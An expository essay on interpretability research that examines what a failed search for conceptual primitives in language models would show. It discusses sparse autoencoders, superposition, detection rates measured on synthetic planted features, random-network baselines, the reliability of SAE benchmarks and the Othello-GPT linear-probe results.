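# What a failure to find conceptual primitives in language models would and would not establish

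## What is being looked for, and what counts as failing to find it

A conceptual primitive in a language model would be a concept that the model does not build out of other concepts and that it uses to build the rest. Interpretability researchers have been trying for several years to extract such concepts from the numbers inside trained models. They have found millions of candidates, and altering some of them changes what a model writes. But no extraction so far accounts for everything a model represents, and two extractions from the same model usually yield different candidates. What this failure means depends on the assumptions behind the search and on which of several different results people are calling a failure.

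### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called an activation, usually made up of a few thousand numbers. Later layers work from these activations, so anything computed earlier about the text that later layers use must be in the activations in some form.

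The numbers come without labels. Researchers first tried to read them one at a time, assuming that each neuron (one entry of the vector) stood for a single thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that this assumption failed because single neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The review divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. The search for primitives belongs mainly to the first step, but researchers can easily mistake a poorly described part for a missing one.

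Researchers replaced the neuron with the direction, a fixed pattern spread over all the entries of the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a representation linear if every feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A feature here is a property of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is in French", though researchers dispute the exact definition. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". On this view, the activation for a passage about cats lies far along the directions for furriness and pointy ears (an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025) and a smaller distance along thousands of others. Only the last step has to be linear. The model may use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out that a passage is about cats,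 as long as the result enters the vector as a multiple of one direction.

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a large model presumably deals in more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models get round this limit by using directions that are not perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the stored number is the first minus the second. The number is 1 if only the first is on, −1 if only the second is on, and 0 if both or neither are on, so those last two cases can't be distinguished. But if each feature is on for one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are on for only one input in ten thousand, and the model has stored two features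 in the space of one with very few errors.

A readout that keeps the positive part for one feature and the negative part for the other recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance in this case. The best purely linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features become. So a linear readout can do badly at retrieving a feature even when the model stores it along a direction.

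Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron can respond to several things even when there are no more features than neurons, and that the standard extraction methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

Put together, these ideas give the equation on which most of the search rests:

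f(x) = A z(x), with z(x) sparse.

Here f(x) is the activation on an input x. The columns of A are directions called atoms, and there may be far more of them than the activation space has dimensions. The entries of z(x) give the amount of each atom in f(x), and "sparse" means that nearly all of them are zero. The hope is that some choice of A consists of true atoms, the directions the model itself uses, and that these stand for basic concepts. The columns of A would then be the primitives, and the nonzero entries of z(x) would show which ones are active on a given token.

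The equation covers only part of that hope, because it requires the parts to recur and combine by addition but doesn't require them to be basic. A direction for the Golden Gate Bridge would satisfy it even if the model had assembled that concept from "bridge" and "San Francisco". Researchers have defined what makes a unit basic in several ways.

### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Researchers have to estimate both A and z from a large sample of activations, since neither comes with the model. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small, separate, two-part network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary.

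The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets every negative number to zero. Out comes a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. This list is the code z, and each position in it belongs to one latent, a unit with its own direction and its own value on each input. The decoder then multiplies the direction of each active latent by its value and adds everything up. The sum is the reconstruction, written f̂(x). Training adjusts both halves together to make this loss small:

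loss = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on latent activity, weighted by λ. Penalizing the number of active latents, known as L0, would be more natural, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. The standard version therefore penalizes the sum of the latents' values. It also holds each decoder direction at length one, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and stretching the directions. Other penalties exist, and the choice among them affects what ends up in the dictionary.

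In a case small enough to check by hand, a two-dimensional layer stores three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement, and it also appears in trained toy models. Suppose that the SAE has already learned exactly these three atoms, its encoder uses the same directions with no added constants, and λ is 0.1.

| | Only the first concept present | First and second concepts present |
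|---|---|---|
| Amounts of the three concepts | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Activation | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) |
| Encoder output before the cut at zero | (2, −1, −1) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) |
| Code | (2, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| Reconstruction | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.75 |
| Charge for activity | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With one concept present, the reconstruction is exact, because the two wrong latents receive negative values and the cut at zero removes them. When a second concept is also present, the overlap between the two directions cancels its signal completely. Its latent stays at zero and the reconstruction misses a quarter of the activation's squared length, although the dictionary contains the right atoms. A slower search through pairs of atoms would have returned the correct code, (2, 1, 0). Older dictionary methods run this kind of search for every activation,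 but according to Barez and colleagues it does not scale to modern language models, which is why the SAE uses a fast encoder. More training of the encoder would not help here. The correct value for the first latent changes slope at the point where the third concept replaces the second, and a weighted sum with a cut at zero can change slope only where the sum is zero.

Real dictionaries range from a few thousand latents to the 16 million that OpenAI researchers trained on activations from GPT-4, with perhaps 30 to 150 active on a typical token. After training, people or another language model describe a latent based on the texts on which it is most active. Researchers can then test the description by intervening on the latent. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) that it had extracted millions of features from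 the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the researchers turned it up, the model claimed to be the bridge.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

All this assumes that features are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states a strong and a weak form of this assumption for a given representation space, such as one layer of one model. The strong form says that all the features a network uses are linear directions, while the weak form says that some are.

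The strong form is easier to refute, and the survey lists several studies that do so by presenting features with inherently nonlinear representations. The weak form has plenty of support, but finding a linear direction for one feature is no reason to conclude that another feature has one. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

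The difference matters a good deal for interpreting a null result. If the strong form held, every feature would have an atom, and a competent and exhaustive search that did not find one would be a serious finding. If only the weak form holds, the model may represent the feature some other way. Since the evidence already favours the weak form, a failed search for a direction always has at least one explanation that is consistent with the existence of primitives.

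### Four results that go by the name of failure

The most literal failure is the part of an activation left over after subtracting the reconstruction, which researchers call dark matter. But Shi and colleagues found the term applied to three different measurements that no one can convert into each other. The first is the share of variance in the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce, and it is the only one that directly measures a reconstruction. The second is the share of influence in a diagram of the model's computation that runs through error terms. The third is the share of prompts that researchers did not explain to their own satisfaction.

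Even that does not measure whether the atoms are right. In the worked example, a perfect dictionary left a quarter of one activation unexplained, but a mostly wrong dictionary can leave nothing unexplained. A dictionary with four atoms instead of three, pointing right, left, up and down, rebuilds every point of the plane exactly with at most two latents, yet the model uses only one of those four directions. A remainder shows that the decomposition is incomplete, but neither its presence nor its absence shows whether the atoms found so far are right.

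In another case, the dictionary has no latent for a concept that the model plainly uses. Anthropic described the millions of features it found as a small subset of the concepts its model had learned, and estimated that finding the full set with the same technique would take far more computation than training the model had. Competent behaviour that depends on a concept is decent evidence that the model uses it, and an intervention on the model's internals that changes such behaviour is better evidence. A successful linear probe (a classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a named property from a weighted sum of activations) is weaker evidence than either because, as Shi and colleagues note, many properties of the input can be read this way even from networks with random weights.

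A latent can also look absent when it isn't. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, so a latent that nobody can name may still represent something the model uses. A latent may also fail to activate on some of the inputs it appears to cover. One of their examples is a latent for words beginning with S that doesn't activate on "short", where a more specific latent activates instead.

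A third result is disagreement between runs. Two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same activations from different random starting points, can learn substantially different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur, with frequent and semantically clear ones recurring more than rare ones. It is slightly odd to call this a failure to find, since each run finds many features, but it casts doubt on whether those features are basic. If a unit appears in one dictionary and not in the next, there is little reason to think it is part of the model's own stock, and nothing in either run indicates which dictionary to trust.

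Finally, dictionaries often do poorly on practical tasks. Shi and colleagues summarise two comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared dictionary methods with prompting, fine-tuning, probes and differences between average activations for steering a model and detecting concepts, and found the dictionaries uncompetitive. Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection under harder conditions, including scarce or mislabelled data. Classifiers built on SAE latents beat ordinary logistic regression on some datasets but did worse on average in every condition.

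These results have greatly reduced enthusiasm for SAEs, which is reasonable if the aim was a better detector. But they show that SAEs fell short in usefulness, which is only indirect evidence about whether primitives exist. A probe for sarcasm, for example, is trained on labelled examples and can use any direction that helps, while a dictionary is trained without those labels. If the model builds sarcasm from dozens of more basic concepts, a perfect dictionary of primitives would have no single latent for sarcasm, and would lose to the probe for that reason. A dictionary of the wrong units might still be useful for steering.

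If a concept is basic and the dictionary has a reliable latent for it, that latent should detect the concept about as well as a probe does. If latents repeatedly do worse than probes on basic concepts, that is some evidence that the latents for those concepts are missing or fail to fire on many instances. But this inference depends on latents being missing, which it would be better to check directly.

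### Three explanations, and how far a conclusion may reach

These results have three possible explanations. First, the primitives may be absent, meaning that the model does not build its concepts from a stock of basic units. What looks like a unit may be, as some researchers have suggested, a by-product of the circuits that carry out the model's computation. Second, the methods may be inadequate, so that the primitives exist but the dictionaries are too small, the encoders too crude or the training objective slightly wrong. Third, the target may be ill-posed, meaning that "the primitives of this model" does not refer to anything definite until someone makes a further choice. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes a version of this point when it notes that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. More than one explanation may be true, and different ones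 may apply to different parts of the same model.

Most of the trouble in arguing from a failed search to one of these explanations comes from sliding between conclusions of very different reach. For a given concept they run as follows:

1. This dictionary has no latent for the concept.
2. This layer has no direction for the concept.
3. No sparse linear code contains the concept, at any layer or across several.
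4. The model has no conceptual primitives.

Even the modest claim that one dictionary lacks a concept needs some care, since the concept might be spread over several latents or represented by one with a misleading description. But researchers can check the claim by inspecting the dictionary's latents.

Inferring that a layer lacks a direction because the dictionary lacks it assumes that the search would have found the direction if it were there. This assumption failed in a study of chess. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from transcripts of moves, a setting where the true state of the board is always known. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well single latents classified properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. The layer therefore contained most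 of the properties that the dictionaries missed.

The same study included 15 strategic concepts. The probes also fell short on 6 of them, which were also the ones on which the dictionaries did worst. For those 6, it is more plausible that the model represents the concept weakly or not at all, but this is still not certain. When two features share one number, a linear readout can recover no more than half the variance, even though other methods can recover both features from the activation almost perfectly.

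To rule out every sparse linear code, rather than just one in a single layer, a search must cover all the places a code could be. A model may assemble a concept gradually over many layers, so a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of it. Some SAE variants reconstruct several layers jointly, and Shi and colleagues mention that latents from one such method were substantially present across most layers. The researchers who trained it considered this consistent with features that span layers, but did not claim to have established that such features exist.

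The last step requires the most assumptions. The first is that any primitive would appear in a sparse linear code, meaning that it would be a single direction and that only a few primitives would be active at a time. The second is that what holds for the concepts researchers looked for holds for all concepts, even though the ones they looked for may be composites and the basic ones may have no names. The third is that "primitive" is defined precisely enough to establish that primitives are absent. The first assumption is in effect the strong linear representation hypothesis, restricted to primitives, and the known counterexamples to that hypothesis count against relying on it. They give a reason to expect that a linear search will miss some of what a model represents, so it is hard to conclude from a failed search that nothing was there.

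## How much a null result says: detection rates measured on known features

The more likely a search was to find a direction if it existed, the more a failed search counts against its existence. This likelihood is the detection rate, s. Nobody can measure it directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of the features the search should find. Researchers have measured it on artificial activations, where they chose the features, and the results range from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent.

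### What one miss is worth

Suppose a researcher looks for 200 concepts in one layer, and 100 of them have a direction there while the other 100 don't. Suppose also that the search never reports a direction that isn't there. It then comes back empty for all 100 of the concepts without a direction, and for 100(1 − s) of the concepts with one. If all the researcher knows about a concept is that the search missed it, the probability that it has no direction is

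100 / (100 + 100(1 − s)) = 1 / (2 − s).

When a search that detects 8 per cent of the features present finds nothing, this probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. It rises to 0.64 if the search detects 43 per cent of them, and to 0.999 if it detects 99.9 per cent. All three detection rates are for sparse autoencoders and come from a single experiment.

The even odds are only for convenience, since a miss multiplies any prior odds of absence by 1/(1 − s). Someone who was 90 per cent confident that a direction exists, perhaps because the model plainly uses the concept, would still be 84 per cent confident after a miss at s = 0.43. If the search also produces false alarms, at a rate f, the factor becomes (1 − f)/(1 − s), and a miss carries no information when f equals s.

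This calculation applies to single directions, but a primitive might take some other form. If only half of a model's primitives were single directions, a search that found 99.9 per cent of directions would find only about 50 per cent of primitives. After a miss, the probability that the primitive is absent would then be 0.67.

Repeating a weak method provides less evidence of absence when the runs tend to miss the same features. If the misses were independent, ten of them at s = 0.08 would raise the probability of absence to 0.70, and fifty would raise it to 0.98. In the extreme case, where every run finds the same 8 per cent of the features and misses the other 92 per cent, the probability stays at 0.52 however many misses follow the first.

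SAEs are probably closer to this extreme than to independence. They minimise similar losses on similar text, so a feature too rare for one to learn is likely to be too rare for the next. Their misses aren't completely dependent, since runs from different random starts return partly different latents. Still, a miss by a method that fails for other reasons, such as a linear probe with labelled examples, should add more evidence that a feature is absent than a miss by another SAE.

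An average detection rate can also mislead about a particular concept. If the 8 per cent of features that a method finds are the most frequent ones, then failing to find a concept is strong evidence that it has no direction when the concept is frequent, but almost no evidence when it is rare, so the figure of 0.52 would be wrong in both cases.

### Planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. To make each activation, they picked about 20 of these directions, multiplied each by a random amount near 1, and added them up. The activations therefore satisfy f(x) = A z(x) exactly, with a known A.

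They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Both numbers match the truth, so a dictionary that is too small or a wrong L0 can't explain a failure. The four kinds differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so one input may have 30 active latents and another 10.
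- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.
- Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the input from a small first group of latents alone, then from a larger group that includes it, and so on.

Korznikov and colleagues counted a planted direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, an angle of less than about 37 degrees. This is a fairly generous standard. They ran one version of the experiment with equally frequent features and another with frequencies from about one input in 16 down to one in 300,000, a long tail like the one real models seem to have.

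| Frequencies | SAE | Share of directions recovered | Probability of absence after one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | TopK | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Equal | BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 0.500 |
| Long-tailed | TopK | 43% | 0.64 |
| Long-tailed | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7–9% | 0.52 |

With equal frequencies, JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost nothing. TopK recovered nearly everything from the same data, so the directions were recoverable and the other three methods failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit on every input makes training less likely to settle on an alternative representation, but they did not test this explanation separately.

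Explained variance did not reveal the failures. The three failing methods reached about 0.67 with equal frequencies, which most researchers would accept as a reasonable reconstruction. With long-tailed frequencies, all four methods reached about 0.71, although one had found roughly five times as many features as the others.

In the long-tailed version, nearly all the recovered features were frequent ones, because the loss from missing a feature depends on how often it is active. Leaving out a feature that is active on a fraction p of inputs, with a magnitude near 1, adds roughly p to the average squared error. A latent that represents the most frequent planted feature therefore reduces the error about 20,000 times as much as one that represents the rarest.

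By the same arithmetic, a dictionary can miss most of the features and still have an atom for most of those active on a typical input, which makes the low detection rates seem less damaging for some purposes. A method that recovered exactly the most frequent 8 per cent of these features would cover about 55 per cent of all the times a feature is active. Recovering the most frequent 43 per cent would cover almost 99 per cent.

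The strength of a null result therefore depends partly on how often conceptual primitives are active. A model that builds many concepts from a primitive should use it whenever it uses any of those concepts, so primitives may be active often. If so, they would be detected at a higher rate than features in general, and a failure to find them would be stronger evidence that the model lacks them. But a model might represent a composite concept with its own direction and leave the component primitives inactive, or an SAE might assign the general concept's activity to a more specific latent. Some primitives may also belong to narrow subjects that rarely come up. It would be unwise to assume the higher rate without measuring it.

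### Larger and more realistic artificial data

The features in that experiment switched on independently of one another, but concepts in text are related. For example, "golden retriever" implies "dog", and "dog" rules out "bird". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial model with this kind of structure in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Most of the features are arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of several siblings can be active at once. Feature frequencies again have a long tail, and some features tend to occur together.

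They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for real models also have fewer latents than the model has features. They matched each latent to the closest planted feature and used the F1 score to measure how well the two coincided across inputs. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. Matryoshka SAEs did best, scoring about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so those features could be read out linearly with higher accuracy than the SAEs achieved.

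The F1 of 0.88 is an average over latents, so it is not a detection rate for features. It measures how well each latent tracks the feature nearest to it and leaves out features that no latent is near. A dictionary with 4,096 latents can give separate latents to at most a quarter of 16,384 features. Even if every latent were perfect, s over the whole set would be at most 0.25, and a miss would raise the probability of absence only to 0.57.

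Searching for a concept by feeding in a few examples lowers the detection rate further, because the right latent may stay inactive on some of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this on a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They had a language model write new texts resembling those on which a latent was most active, then checked whether the latent responded. Most did, but of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

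Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79 per cent of the new texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. The figure for held-out real examples was 83 per cent, so poor texts do not explain the misses. If a latent responds to a fifth of suitable texts and its misses are independent, it will miss five in a row about a third of the time. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, so enlarging a dictionary to catch more features may make each latent a less reliable sign of its concept. Tian and colleagues had to leave out most latents of the widest dictionaries, some because they were too rare to test, so the sensitivity of latents for rare features is unknown.

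### How far planted data resemble a real model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of their artificial activations to a layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also reproduced several findings from SAEs on language models. For example, labelled probes beat latents, and a higher L0 makes latents detect more of a feature's occurrences but also produce more false positives. The SAEs with the best reconstruction did not have the best latents. Matching pursuit, a method that picks its latents one after another, had the highest explained variance but some of the worst matches to the planted features.

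Similar failures in synthetic and real models are decent evidence of a similar cause, but they don't establish it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that nobody knows how to set the number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy to match a real model. Real networks may also contain phenomena that no one has thought to include in the synthetic ones.

The smaller experiment leaves out the correlations between features found in real models, and its space is unusually crowded. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding correlations would only make recovery harder, which seems right. But the crowding makes recovery harder than it would be in a real model. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate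 that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need roughly a billion features to produce that much overlap. Real dictionaries could therefore have recovery rates above the 7 to 9 per cent found here, and it would be a mistake to treat those rates as measurements of a real dictionary.

Even the ranking of methods depends on the set-up. Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which left out plain TopK and used different training settings and a different measure of recovery. Detection rates evidently apply to a whole procedure, including its settings, so a researcher who wants to know how much a null result shows needs the rate for the procedure that produced it.

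Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further, attributing the bottleneck to SAEs and their training rather than to the linear representation hypothesis, because SAEs fall short even on data where every feature is a direction by construction. Their result does undercut one argument against the hypothesis, since it shows that SAEs would be imperfect even if it were true. But SAEs may also fail on language models because some features there aren't directions, and tests on data that contain only directions can't rule that out.

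### Random controls on real models

Researchers have no list of true features for real activations, so they rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on what an SAE has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with SAEs that had one part fixed or constrained. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. In another, they froze the encoder at random values, so chance determined which inputs activated a latent most strongly, and training adjusted only the activation threshold and the decoder. In a third, they let the decoder directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

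They compared these SAEs using several scores. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts, from a description of a latent, whether a new text activates it. Guessing would score 0.5. The probing score measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession. In the editing test, researchers swap latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and check whether the model's answer for the country Paris is in changes to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French. The table gives the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160.

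| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with the loosely constrained decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The SAE with a frozen encoder scored lower, but about 30 per cent of its latents still scored above 0.7.

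Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result somewhat when they say that the random baselines match trained SAEs. They take the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In their own significance tests, across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE did better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

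The loosely held decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to an entirely different direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So these latents could learn a good deal about real features without fully aligning with them.

Still, the gaps are much smaller than they should be if the scores measured how well the SAE had recovered the model's own directions. A dictionary whose atoms are frozen at random values has not learned those directions, yet its best latent identifies concepts nearly as well as a trained dictionary's. Korznikov and colleagues give the dictionary's size as one reason, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will line up with almost any concept by chance.

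In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the latents' interpretability scores were close to those from the trained models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each token received fresh random numbers every time it appeared.

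The assumption that a search has no false alarms can fail. A researcher who counts interpretable latents as evidence of learned concepts would find many such latents in a random network, which has learned no concepts. These latents do carry information, since Heap and colleagues found that many of them respond to one token or a few, and a random network preserves the information about which token it received. The researcher's mistake would be to treat such a latent as something the model learned.

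### Whether the scores can certify a failure

Even if high scores can't certify that an SAE has found the right features, low scores might show that it hasn't. Chanin tested this by auditing SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE scores, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, where their real quality is known, and added a constructed "perfect" SAE whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most frequent planted features.

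One score, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as treating "doctor" and "male" as the same thing. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin raised the number of deleted latents to 50 or more, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Another score, targeted probe perturbation, had essentially no correlation with how well the SAE's directions matched the planted ones. On a real model, both scores could fall as training went on.

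Probing was more reliable, and a version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable score in the audit. But probing scores near the maximum can't separate a fairly good dictionary from an excellent one. With 16 latents per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single planted features, although their average match to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The scores are also noisy. Chanin evaluated the same SAE several times with different random seeds and found that, for probing with a single latent, two single runs have to differ by 0.035 before the difference means anything. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above differ by about 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds and used a different SAE, so the threshold doesn't transfer exactly, but some of the "matches" between trained and random dictionaries may be due more to an imprecise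 test than to equally good dictionaries.

An SAE can therefore score well with random atoms or badly with perfect ones. On real activations, TopK's frozen versions again scored close to the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that its excellent recovery of planted directions is an artefact of the simplified data. They may be right, but they base this on scores that they have just argued can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true features. TopK's detection rate on a real model remains unknown.

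### What defenders of SAEs reply

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results on random networks as valid but thought that the automated interpretability pipeline partly explained them. On this view, the scoring is partly at fault, and the SAEs may be finding more in trained models than the scores show.

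Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grows in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there stand for more abstract things, but stays low in random networks. The dictionaries from trained and random networks therefore differ in a way that the usual scores don't reflect.

Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons in which trained networks did better than random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. The chess result is more informative because it uses known properties of the board instead of a language model's descriptions. But Heap and colleagues suspect that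 board games are a poor guide to language, because useful concepts tend to be sparse already in language inputs but may not be in chess inputs.

Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on SAEs, which seems fair. The replies make a good case that SAEs on trained models pick up something the models have learned, but they don't include a detection rate. Without one, defenders of SAEs can't infer any more than critics can from an SAE's failure to find a concept.

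### Othello-GPT and the wrong question

Every calculation so far assumes that the researcher is looking for the right thing. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 per cent. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or no disc.

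The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, only somewhat better than on a network with random weights. Probes with an additional nonlinear layer got the error below 2 per cent, and using them to alter the activations changed the model's moves accordingly. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation the model had of the board did not have a simple linear form. The null result for linear probes was careful by the standards of the field, because the researchers had labels for every square, millions of games and a baseline.

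In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. In their tests, linear probes scored 62 to 75 per cent for black and white, depending on the layer, and 91 to 99.6 per cent for mine and yours.

A linear probe has trouble reading a disc's colour because colour depends on the product of two labels. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t reproduces this product, because for either value of m the disc is black on about half of the turns and white on the other half. A linear probe can learn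 which squares are empty, but it more or less has to guess the colour of each disc. About 53 per cent of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the rest at random would therefore score about 76 per cent, close to the 75 per cent at which the black-and-white probes levelled off.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to change a single square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 without the intervention. This check was necessary because linear probes can read a board state that the model does not use to choose its next move, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports for a one-layer Othello model.

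*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* takes the episode to show that a claim about linear representation is only well defined once the feature, model, layer and data are specified. The episode is also a good example for primitives, because "black" looked like the basic concept to the people who built the probes, but for this model it is a composite of "mine" and whose turn it is. The black-and-white probes had a detection rate of about zero for the direction the model really had, and more games or longer training would not have raised it.

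An SAE doesn't need labels, so it could in principle have found the "mine" directions without anyone thinking of them. But someone has to interpret its latents, and a perfect latent for "mine" on a given square would look like noise when compared with a list of black and white discs. The rules of Othello supply both sets of labels for every position, but nobody has a list of the alternative descriptions to try on a language model. When a probe fails to find a familiar concept, that concept may be a composite of features the model does represent.

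## How the choice of sparsity objective decides what is found

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but what it finds depends on its training objective, because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Under the usual objectives, a dictionary that lacks a concept can have a lower loss than one that contains it, even if the model has a clean direction for the concept and both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly. In that case, the search misses the concept because of the objective, not because the model lacks it.

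### Sparsity as an assumption

When a dictionary has more atoms than the activation space has dimensions, the equation f(x) = A z(x) usually has infinitely many solutions for a given activation. Researchers choose among them by asking for a code with few nonzero entries. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that they have to decide on a target for L0, the number of nonzero entries, which they set directly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs and through the penalty weight in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. An L0 of 50 is therefore no evidence that the model uses about 50 concepts per token.

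Researchers use sparsity partly because they cannot train for interpretability directly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, explain that human ratings supply no gradient, so researchers use sparsity as a stand-in. They also believe that any one token involves only a few of the concepts the model represents. This is plausible for concepts like the Golden Gate Bridge, but less obvious for ones like "noun" or "English text", which apply to a large share of tokens and are general enough to be candidates for primitives.

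### What each objective rewards

The standard L1 penalty grows with the sum of the latents' values, so it biases those values downwards, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and its concept is present in amount a. If the latent's value is z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, a concept present in amount 2 gets the value 1.95, and one present in amount 0.04 gets zero. To reduce shrinkage, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes using one part of the encoder to select which latents are active and another to estimate their values, so that the penalty mainly affects the selection.

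An L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every active latent, whatever its value. It is usually paired with JumpReLU, which leaves values above its threshold unchanged. In the one-latent case, keeping the latent lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ, so weak concepts still disappear, but the others keep their full size.

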